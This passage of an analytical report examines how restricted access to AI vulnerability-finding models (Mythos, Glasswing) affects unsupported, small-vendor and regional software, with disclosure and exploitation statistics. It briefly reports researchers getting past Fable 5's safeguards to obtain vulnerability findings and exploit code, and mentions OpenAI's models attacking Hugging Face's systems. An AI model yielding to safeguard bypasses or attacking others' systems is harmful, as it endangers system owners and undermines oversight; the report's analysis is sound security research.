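Old versions of active projects have a similar problem. Chainguard, which sells maintained versions of open-source software, runs a project called Athena that collects the results of AI scans and produces patches. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company explains that many of the flaws affect only old versions. The maintainers had fixed them in the current version, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had filed a CVE, so security scanners don't flag them. The maintainers usually won't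 repair a version they have since rewritten. Chainguard decided to publish patches and warnings for the first 50 of these flaws itself. It has separate plans for projects that nobody maintains.

### Products past their vendor's support

*Exploring the Network Edge* (VulnCheck, 2026) found that more than 40% of the 181 exploited vulnerabilities it covered in routers, firewalls and other edge devices were in end-of-life products, which the vendor no longer updates. The figure is commonly overstated as a share of all vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, including by Cybersecurity Dive and the opinion piece on proprietary software in Infosecurity Magazine. The mistake is understandable, because the report's list of key findings doesn't mention that the figure covers only edge devices.

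VulnCheck classified a device as end-of-life if its vendor said so or had released no update for five years, and as likely end-of-life after two years without an update. Of the 181 flaws, 61 were in end-of-life devices and 16 were in likely end-of-life devices, a total of 77 (42.5%). Those 77 were about 9% of all 884 flaws exploited that year. The full share of exploited flaws in unsupported products is probably higher, because some of the roughly 700 flaws outside the 181 must also have been in such products.

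A separate figure of 40% comes from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco. Its *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* reports that 40% of the 100 most exploited vulnerabilities involved end-of-life devices. Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old* adds that 23% directly affected network devices, so the 40% presumably includes other equipment. Cisco sells replacements for old equipment, but its finding fits VulnCheck's reasonably well.

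Neither figure shows that attackers prefer unsupported devices. If 42.5% of all edge devices in use are past support, attackers choosing at random would produce the same result. VulnCheck has better evidence for botnets, networks of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely. Botnets used 35 of the 181 flaws. VulnCheck reports that 65% of these were in unsupported or probably unsupported devices, although its own breakdown gives 21 out of 35, or 60%. Both shares are higher than the roughly 38% among the other 146 flaws.

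VulnCheck linked seven of the flaws to ransomware gangs. All seven were in business equipment from Fortinet, SonicWall, Ivanti and Citrix, and botnets used none of them. Someone with a hijacked home router may never notice, because the botnet's operators mostly use it to attack other people. Counting exploited flaws gives a flaw in that router the same weight as one in a firewall that a gang uses to shut down a company.

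CISA's catalogue includes 43 of the 181 flaws, and 27.9% of those 43 are in end-of-life devices. The share is lower partly because flaws in old routers often have no fix, which usually keeps them out of the catalogue.

The D-Link DSL-2750U, a home router that D-Link no longer supports, is a typical case. Someone published an exploit for it in July 2015, but the flaw had no CVE until VulnCheck issued one in 2025, after monitoring systems had detected attacks. VulnCheck says manufacturers have often failed to respond when it reported flaws that attackers were already using.

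Even if D-Link had early access to Mythos Preview, owners of this router would be no safer unless the company decided to support it again. AI could make support cheaper by writing the fixes, but D-Link would still have to test them on old hardware, and it would rather sell people a new router.

Unsupported equipment usually has to be replaced, which takes time even when someone can order it. In February 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies 12 months to remove the edge devices on its list of unsupported equipment. Most owners have no such deadline. Cisco says owners put off replacing equipment because it has worked for years and taking it offline can disrupt the business. In spring 2025, attackers got into an Estonian library's systems through an email server and website software that were both long past support, then spread malware, according to *2025 brought another record number of vulnerabilities*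 by RIA, the state cybersecurity authority. A library is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to notice that its software is no longer supported.

### Small vendors

Small vendors usually have someone who can fix the product and a way to send out updates. But these vendors may never have received a vulnerability report, and their few developers must fit security work around everything else.

The clearest evidence that attackers target small developers' software comes from WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Thousands of small developers sell or give away plugins for it, such as contact forms and booking calendars. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. A third were in website management systems, and many of those were in WordPress plugins.

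We know about these attacks largely because some security firms specialise in WordPress. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited plugin flaws since 2024 to three of these firms, Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, which began issuing many more CVEs. Patchstack was the first to report attacks on 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other source. No comparable firm monitors dental booking systems, so attacks on them could be just as common without appearing in the catalogue. Vendors that sell in only one country may be even harder for outsiders to monitor.

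Plugins also differ from most small products because an attacker can automatically find the sites that use them and attack them all the same way. Some have more users than many well-known business products. Plugins have few developers, which limits how fast a fix appears, but their users may together be very valuable to an attacker.

The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the largest neglected area is closed-source code built into equipment. Its examples include hospital infusion pumps whose software may not have changed since regulators certified them, sometimes more than a decade ago, and cars whose code is spread across dozens of control units from different suppliers. A supplier may write a fix in a day and then wait months for the equipment maker to test and install it. The author gives no figures for how many flaws such code contains, so the claim that it is worse than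 open-source software is only a reasonable guess.

### In-house software and slow organisations

An organisation that writes its own software has the code, the right to change it and control of the computers it runs on. That should make in-house software the easiest kind to fix, provided someone there still understands it.

Often the programmer left years ago, and the program relies on components that nobody is willing to change. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2* describes old components such as PHPUnit and Log4j as so tightly built into some applications that a company can't update them without risking a breakdown. Both were among the most attacked components of 2025, although PHPUnit's flaw dates from 2017 and Log4j's from 2021. An AI scan of such an application would mostly find problems its owner already has reason to suspect.

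Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organisations that rely heavily on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. They contrast them with companies such as Google, which can quickly put new defensive techniques into practice. Murphy and Stone think most companies won't respond to a growing threat in time, although debates about whether AI favours attackers or defenders usually assume that defenders will respond.

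They first argue that these organisations have survived so far for three reasons. Vulnerable companies have always outnumbered skilled attackers, each attack has taken a lot of human work, and fear of arrest has kept some people away from crime. A company could therefore neglect security and probably not be attacked. AI weakens all three protections by doing much of the work, helping less skilled people to attack, and removing the personal habits that investigators use to recognise an attacker. It also turns published fixes into exploits faster, so a company that waits two months to patch is much easier to attack.

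AI helps defenders too, but Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to gain less from it. Better code from their suppliers will reach them if they install the updates. Tools that list an organisation's computers or spot intruders take work to adapt to its mix of systems, and many of these organisations can't spare the staff. If attacks rise suddenly, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of security experts.

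There is good evidence that many organisations are slow to secure their systems. A UK government survey found that 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, cites Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

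Murphy and Stone's two main cases are less representative. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source toolkit, and patched it within days on every system except one old web application that staff had overlooked. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before anyone noticed in late July. An internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory years earlier. The WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers the same year, two months after Microsoft released a fix, and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

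These cases show how much damage late patching can do, but not that attackers were ignoring small companies because the profits were too low. Equifax was an obviously valuable target, and WannaCry spread automatically, without anyone selecting its victims. The central claim about costs therefore rests mainly on economic reasoning like that of Florêncio and Herley. Murphy and Stone also assume, without defending it in detail, that AI will keep improving and that criminals will get models that help them. AI has kept improving since 2025, and restricted access is meant to delay criminals from getting such models.

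Both the Struts flaw and the Windows flaw had fixes before the attacks. Users who don't install a fix remain exposed, even if other users of the same product are protected. If Mythos Preview helps Microsoft find and fix a thousand flaws, a company that doesn't install the updates still has all thousand flaws, and attackers can study the fixes to find those flaws.

Murphy and Stone's argument does not depend on displacement. They expect more attacks on trailing-edge organisations because attacking will take few resources, and they would expect the same if browsers had never become harder to break.

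### When a model is not enough

Some organisations already have a strong model but can't act on the vulnerabilities it finds. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), a Chainguard executive said that banks had approached the company after finding vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix". Chainguard sells help with this problem, but the claim is believable because banks run a great deal of software that they didn't write and can't change.

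Flaws found by AI models don't always get fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reported flaws were fixed under different programmes. Google's Big Sleep team sent outside maintainers 87 carefully selected reports, and 82 of the flaws had been fixed by October 2026. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and 165 had led to fixes by November. The programmes looked at different software and some reports were newer than others, so the way of reporting can't explain the whole difference.

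CVE records suggest the same. From January to October 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for flaws in their own software as a year earlier, while researchers and other outsiders issued 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI discovery seems to help most among those who make the fixes. But Oracle, Microsoft and Chrome were among the largest contributors to the overall increase, so a vendor with three developers may gain much less.

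As a rough illustration, suppose every software maker gets the best model, half of them act on what it finds, half of those can write a good fix, and 60% of their users install it. This protects 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%, of installations. If the model also writes every fix perfectly, the figure doubles to 30%. Raising it further would require more makers to respond or more users to update, and a better model does little to change either.

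The real figures are unknown and differ between kinds of software. Access could greatly help a small vendor with a working update system, or a hospital with its own programmers. A volunteer maintainer would benefit if the model, or a company that uses their project, did most of the repair work. An abandoned library or an unsupported router would stay exposed whether Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to fifty organisations or to everyone.

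Restricted access isn't the reason that last group is unprotected. It may even help the owners for a while by keeping strong models from attackers, but only if they use the time to replace or disconnect software that nobody will fix. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) argues that finding flaws while ignoring whether projects can respond is likely to fail. For software that no one maintains, a longer list of flaws mainly helps attackers.

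## Does access by country leave regional software exposed?

A company that makes tax software may have good programmers and a working update system but still be unable to use the best models because of where it is or who owns it. This matters for regional software, which people use mainly in one country or language area, because foreign defenders seldom examine it. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China and Russia. Companies in most other countries spent part of 2026 waiting for decisions in Washington. But for a small vendor in South Korea or Ukraine, size has probably been a bigger obstacle than nationality.

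### Who is shut out

Anthropic has long refused to serve certain countries, but some companies from those countries got access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The announcement names only China, but the rule covers all unsupported regions, which include Russia, North Korea and Iran according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to RTÉ.

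Protection depends on who makes the software, not on who uses it. People in China who run Windows benefit when Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw, but people who use WPS Office, a Chinese rival to Microsoft Office, don't get that benefit because its maker can't use the model. If a Chinese group bought a German payroll company, the German customers would lose the protection too.

Anthropic's reason for restricting access by country is that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services. This argument is strong for vulnerabilities because, since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese vendor that scanned its code with Mythos might therefore have to tell the state about a flaw before users had the fix.

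### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so most of what we know about it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

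The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order took a useful model away from foreign defenders without keeping the technique from attackers.

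On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5, which blocks most cyber work, returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. American and foreign defenders were equally cut off for the first two weeks, and their access differed only as the restrictions eased.

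Foreign partners may also have kept access to an older model. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the order did not affect its other models, which should include Mythos Preview. But the European Union, which had been offered access after weeks of negotiations, lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI faced similar pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that it first released GPT‑5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved.

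tbreak reported that Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and limited it to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's product page confirms that access was limited to a small set of vetted organisations but lists no nationality requirement. Anthropic also mentioned no such requirement in August, when it opened Mythos 5 scans to its Enterprise customers. A Dutch software company on that plan could therefore still get its code scanned, but by Mythos 5 rather than Mythos 5.1.

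The access rules in December are looser. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest model as available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes and does not mention a US-only limit. It does not relax the 2025 ban on companies from unsupported regions.

### What other countries have obtained

Glasswing's first members were mostly American, and before June the only governments with Mythos Preview were those of the United States and Britain, according to Information Age. Anthropic expanded access to more than 15 countries in June but didn't name them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 from the *Financial Times*: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in western Europe. The list doesn't include Ukraine or any country in Africa, Latin America or South-East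 Asia, but it is incomplete, so the expansion may have included other countries.

Australia's cyber intelligence agency welcomed the expansion of access, which included the Australian government and private companies. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that European officials and other allies complained after the June order about depending on decisions in Washington. At the G7 summit, governments discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the strongest models. Chatham House expects this to increase fears of a security gap between countries that have access and those that don't.

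*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported in August that Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to use their models for defence. This could indirectly protect some regional software. If a bank requires its customers to install a particular program, it can scan the program or refuse to renew the maker's contract until the maker does. But the bank would need the source code, and someone there would have to consider the program's security the bank's responsibility.

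A country can have Glasswing members while most of its regional software remains unprotected. A program on every South Korean's computer would reach about 52 million people, about half the 100 million that Anthropic cites for most partners. Only about 16 countries have 100 million inhabitants, including China and Russia. Members from smaller countries are therefore more likely to be companies with customers abroad than makers of a national tax program.

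The verification tiers that opened in October have no such size requirement, and the price is manageable. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. A program with a million lines of code might be 10 million tokens, so reading it once would cost $80. A thorough scan needs many readings and a lot of output, but it should still cost far less than a programmer's salary.

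Confidentiality may be a harder problem. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Companies that make software for tax offices or the police may not be allowed to send their code to a foreign company, let alone one that stores it for a month. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that would keep the data on the customer's own systems, and some existing customers are exempt from the 30-day rule.

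### Why attackers choose national software

A program used in only one country can be an excellent target for someone who wants to attack that country. Suppose 400,000 companies in a country use the same tax program and 20,000 use a well-known foreign firewall. An extortion gang that will take money from anyone may prefer to attack the firewall because it has many more customers in other countries. A hostile government that wants to disrupt this country's economy could reach 20 times as many companies through the tax program.

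Users also can't easily stop using software that the law or their bank requires. A company that hears about a security problem in its chat app can switch to another one, but it still needs the required software to file its taxes. The maker of that software therefore has less to lose from poor security than a company with competitors would.

Foreign researchers have little reason to look at such programs. The documentation may exist only in Korean or Ukrainian, and running the program may require a local bank account or company number. These obstacles do little to stop the attackers who matter most, since North Korean hackers read Korean and many Russians can get through a Ukrainian manual. AI models can now translate the manual for everyone else, which helps friendly researchers as much as attackers but doesn't give those researchers a reason to look.

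### M.E.Doc and NotPetya

In 2017, about 400,000 Ukrainian customers used the accounting program M.E.Doc, many of them to file their taxes. Hackers from Russia's military intelligence service broke into its maker's network and hid a backdoor in several of that spring's updates. On 27 June they used the backdoor to spread NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data.

Once inside a company, NotPetya spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March and stole passwords from the memory of infected computers, which let it into machines that had the fix. Companies with an office in Ukraine lost computers worldwide. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers, and the US government estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

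A search for flaws in M.E.Doc's code might not have prevented this, because the attackers added the backdoor after breaking into the company's network. Access to a model could have helped if the company had used it to check every update for code its programmers hadn't written, or to test its servers.

Many of the victims had much better security than M.E.Doc's maker and used the program only because they needed it in Ukraine. A company with offices in 40 countries may have to install 40 different tax programs. Large companies therefore have a selfish reason to want regional software protected, even if they can already use the best models on their own code.

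### Lazarus and South Korean security programs

Many South Korean banks and public bodies require people to install security programs before using their websites. In April 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Lazarus, a hacking group run by the North Korean state, had exploited this software to break into at least six South Korean organisations, including companies in finance, telecommunications and chip-making.

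Lazarus first planted code on South Korean news sites to send selected visitors to a malicious page. That page probably exploited a flaw in Cross EX, a program that lets the security tools work in different browsers. Once Lazarus controlled one computer, it used a flaw in Innorix Agent, a file-transfer program, to reach others on the same network. While investigating, Kaspersky found another flaw in Innorix Agent that attackers weren't known to have used, and reported it so the maker could fix it.

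Kaspersky is based in Moscow, so Anthropic's rules probably bar it from using Claude. A ban meant to keep strong models from the Russian state can therefore also deny them to one of the few foreign companies that examine South Korean software closely. The ban may well be justified anyway, but the added risk falls on users in South Korea, a country friendly to the United States.

Neither case can be evidence of displacement, because both happened before AI companies began restricting access. Each attacker also wanted victims in a particular country. Russia would have had good reason to use M.E.Doc against Ukraine even if Windows had been much weaker, and Lazarus needed software that South Koreans had on their computers.

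### Can Chinese models fill the gap?

Chinese companies have strong models of their own and often release them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Vendors in Russia and Iran can use these models, and so can South Korean or Ukrainian vendors that Anthropic hasn't approved. Running a model on their own computers also solves the confidentiality problem, since vendors don't have to send their code to another company.

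On simple cyber tasks, these models aren't far behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4‑Pro was five months behind. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. But Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners have, came after February, so the four-month figure doesn't measure how far GLM‑5.2 is behind it.

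The two institutes also tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading US models on much harder tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the exact scores.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM‑5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
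| Score for writing exploits for known flaws in V8 | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Exploits that ran any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

These results probably understate how useful the Chinese models are for defence. In the exploit test, the model must write an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. A vendor that wants to fix its own program mainly needs to find and repair flaws, and a payroll program is usually much easier to examine than V8. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards. A vendor without special access would have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the institutes requested.

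The Decoder offers a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable refuses advanced requests for help with attacks, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. If that's right, restricting what public models will do also slows their foreign competitors, but mostly at the tasks that attackers need.

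The size of the gap depends on what is measured. In April CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models overall, compared with the five months UK AISI found on simple cyber tasks. All of these evaluations are at least four months old, and both Chinese and American companies have released new models since.

Being a few months behind may matter more for software in excluded countries than elsewhere. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. A Chinese or Iranian vendor may therefore face an attacker with a stronger model than its own, whereas Glasswing's partners got a head start over attackers.

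A country would also need more than a model to protect its regional software. Glasswing's members received usage credits and help checking the model's findings, and somebody had to decide which programs to scan first. There is little public evidence that China or any other excluded country has set up a similar national defensive programme around its own models, though such a programme could well be secret. One of the clearest examples of a Chinese model helping defenders comes from the United States. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese model GLM‑5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

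## What happened to attacks and security research after Project Glasswing began?

The first companies to get Mythos Preview soon published far more flaws in their own products, and some outside researchers turned to other companies' code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) analysed the records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, and its results for companies and researchers are fairly clear. It is still unknown whether attackers also turned to other companies' code, mainly because they exploit so few flaws that even a large move would be hard to see.

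### Companies with and without Mythos

The 13 members of Mosk's protected group are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, which Anthropic barred from joining throughout. Mosk also uses 26 large companies from outside China that were not members at the launch, including Oracle, Adobe, Fortinet and five banks. Some of these may have joined in the June expansion, so comparisons with them stop at the end of May.

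The method is difference-in-differences, with this equation:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β·Glasswingᵢ·Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws in company i's products published in month t. The constant αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker. The constant δₜ accounts for anything that raised disclosures everywhere in a given month, such as a better public AI model. Glasswingᵢ·Postₜ is 1 for a protected company once it has access and 0 otherwise, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained. Logarithms put the comparison in terms of percentage growth, which makes sense for companies of such different sizes, and adding 1 allows the data to include months with no published flaws.

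β measures the effect of access, provided that disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. From October 2025 to September 2026 it comes to 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws a month for a company that used to publish 29. With only 13 protected companies this is a rough figure, and a method suited to small groups gives a range from 40% to 240%.

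The monthly averages for a few companies show how uneven the change was.

| Company | Access to Mythos | Before April 2026 | April–May | June–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | From the launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | From the launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Linux Foundation | From the launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not at the launch | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Fortinet | Not at the launch | 16 | 20 | 8 |
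| Tenda (routers) | Barred | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| 240 other Chinese vendors, together | Barred | 34 | 10 | 23 |

Oracle's jump shows why Mosk stops using the 26 large companies after May. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June or used another company's model.

The bottom row is the study's closest measure of regional software from small vendors. The fall there partly reflects a change in reporting, because China's national database has almost stopped publishing flaws that appear nowhere else. Still, there is no sign that anyone was finding many more flaws in these products while Google's total rose almost tenfold.

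### How solid is the 120%?

Mosk's result holds up in most of the checks. With a false Glasswing start date of April 2025, the estimated effect is about −3%, which is near zero, as it should be. The estimate is between 100% and 139% when any one company is left out, 99% when the protected companies are allowed their own upward trend, and about 90% when only the 27 best-known Chinese companies are used.

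Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month, up from 46, and outside researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products too. These increases suggest that tighter disclosure rules in China did not produce a false effect by holding Chinese numbers down.

The comparison with the 26 large companies shows a less impressive increase of 40%, which is only borderline significant, although the comparison covers just the first two months. These companies could also use good American models that Chinese companies could not.

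Anthropic's ban raises a similar problem for the main result, because it covered all the company's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk estimates a separate effect for the protected companies from February onwards, the Mythos effect shrinks to about 63%. That may be too low, because many launch partners were already using Mythos in March, and this version counts March as part of the earlier effect. The study also compares Mythos with weaker AI tools, so it can't measure the effect of Mythos compared with no AI.

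The increase included serious flaws. Those with a high potential impact rose about two and a half times. Flaws that a remote attacker can exploit without an account roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the protected companies were not just clearing a backlog.

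Fixing didn't slow down, at least for the flaws Mosk could follow. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records when it sends each report and when the fix arrives. Its records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic said in May that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

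Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, found a similar surge in published flaws rated "high" or "critical". The 21 major software makers and open-source projects it counted published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. At least ten of the 21 belong to companies in Mosk's protected group, and the others include Oracle, Samsung and Mozilla.

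The total for all other organisations grew much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals for all organisations that issue CVEs. In the first quarter, they published an average of 2,289 serious flaws a month, of which the 21 major organisations accounted for at most 490. The others therefore published at least 1,799 a month, compared with about 2,900 in July. That is a rise of at most 62%, while the major organisations' output rose about fivefold or more. The comparison is approximate because Epoch revises its figures as flaws receive severity scores. The total for all organisations rose further, to about 8,500 serious flaws in October, then fell to about 8,000 in November. Some of the rise since July may come from smaller vendors catching up.

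A wider exposure gap is likely, because protected companies are removing flaws much faster than others, but this evidence doesn't show how wide the gap is. Disclosure counts include only flaws that someone has found, so a product with few disclosures may be safe or may not have been examined.

### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw published in 2024 and did not work for a protected company. For each, Mosk calculated what share of their 2024 findings was in protected companies' products, then counted their findings every month from January 2025 to September 2026. The gap of a year between the 2024 findings and the start of Project Glasswing matters because people chosen for finding many Microsoft flaws in one month will usually find fewer the next, whatever Microsoft does.

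After the launch, researchers who had worked only on protected companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, compared with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about 2.5 times as many in other non-Chinese code. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had not stopped looking. Mosk attributes the shift to the companies' own AI-assisted teams finding flaws first, which made it less worthwhile for outsiders to look.

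This is good news for unprotected software, but the effect is small. Only 981 of the researchers had done more than half of their 2024 work on protected companies' products. Before the launch, they each reported an average of 0.078 flaws a month in those products and 0.020 elsewhere. Applying Mosk's percentages to the whole group gives about 43 fewer flaws a month in protected companies' code and 28 more in other code. All issuers published a total of 7,815 CVEs in June, so the extra 28 are less than half a percent of that total.

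The percentages are also uncertain. The data fit a fall of anywhere from 7% to 80% in findings in protected companies' code, and between 1.1 and 5.3 times as many findings in other code. The specialists' findings in protected products had been unusually high in early 2025 and were already drifting down, so part of the fall would probably have happened without Glasswing. Most of the shift to other code came after June rather than right after the launch.

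Outsiders as a whole reported three times as many flaws to the protected companies, up from 18 to 54 a month for the average company, so the 57% does not show a drop in outside attention to them. Most of the increase came from people with no credited flaws in 2024, many of whom probably had help from public AI models. Flaws credited to people who already had credits in 2024 also roughly doubled. The specialists therefore found fewer flaws relative to other researchers, but the number they found may have fallen by much less than 57%, if it fell at all.

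So some experienced researchers moved away from the big products while many new ones started working on them. It isn't clear what less widely used software gained. Mosk's "other non-Chinese code" includes both Oracle's databases and the smallest WordPress plugin, and a browser specialist who gives up on Chrome may well prefer to work on Oracle.

The results also don't isolate the effect of restricting access. If everyone had received Mythos in April, Google would still have found many of the easy flaws in Chrome first, and outsiders would have had a better tool for finding the rest. Mosk compares researchers with different specialities, none of whom had Mythos, so the study shows how they responded when vendors got a strong model, but not how they would have responded if they had also had it.

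### Attacks on the protected companies

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the protected companies' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies, and the share already exploited on the day of publication fell by about 70%. Relative to the 26 large companies, the fall in the one-month share was not significant, but the share exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds.

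These falls could mostly reflect an increase in published flaws rather than a decrease in attacks. Suppose a company publishes 300 flaws and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 2%. If the company then scans its code and publishes another 300 flaws that no attacker knew about, the share drops to 1% while the number of attacks stays the same. In an extreme case, Microsoft's August update fixed 418 flaws, of which attackers were exploiting one (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*).

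The same dilution has happened across all software. In VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the ratio of newly exploited flaws to CVEs published in the same period fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later, although most of this software had no special protection.

To find out whether attacks fell, Mosk had to count exploited flaws instead of calculating shares. The estimate for flaws exploited within three months is −0.413 on the logarithmic scale, a fall of 34% relative to the 26 large companies. Its standard error is 0.375, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.148 to 0.322, or from a 68% fall to a 38% rise.

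Mosk writes that the number "did not change", but the data are also compatible with attackers giving up two thirds of these attacks. Mosk is more cautious about the falling shares, calling them "suggestive rather than established".

This uncertainty makes it impossible to calculate a displaced share, because protection may have prevented many attacks or none. If attackers have not yet left the protected products, no attacks have been displaced.

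It may also be too early to see a change. The comparison with large companies includes only two months of flaws published after the launch. Mosk points out that attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Glasswing began. The Symantec data on how long attackers keep using old exploits suggest the same.

The comparison groups also have weaknesses. Attackers who gave up on Cisco's firewalls might have turned to those of Fortinet, one of the 26 comparison companies, which would make the protective effect look larger than it was. Evidence about Chinese products arrives so slowly that in the main window Mosk found only eight of their flaws exploited within three months, against 59 for the protected companies. Neither comparison covers the long tail of software.

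Another of Mosk's findings does bear on whether displacement is possible. The number of flaws in protected companies' software with public exploit code, which anyone can download and adapt, rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attacks didn't rise with it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, they are passing up usable exploits because they lack the time or the people, and they could move to other targets when a favourite one gets harder to attack.

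Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws found by AI. VulnCheck had identified 1,061 such flaws by the middle of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 9 November attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Many of these flaws are recent, so the number exploited will probably grow.

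### Why a shift would be hard to see

Mosk's figures for the 27 months before the launch can be used to work out how large an effect displacement would have on the data. The monthly numbers below are calculated from the percentages.

| Group | Flaws published | Exploited within 90 days | Number a month | All exploited by October 2026 | Share of these on CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected companies | 9,246 | 1.83% | 6.3 | 221 | 72% |
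| 26 large companies | 5,287 | 1.10% | 2.2 | 75 | 52% |
| Chinese companies | 3,906 | 0.61% | 0.9 | 63 | 6% |
| All other companies | 84,790 | 0.98% | 30.8 | 1,265 | 16% |

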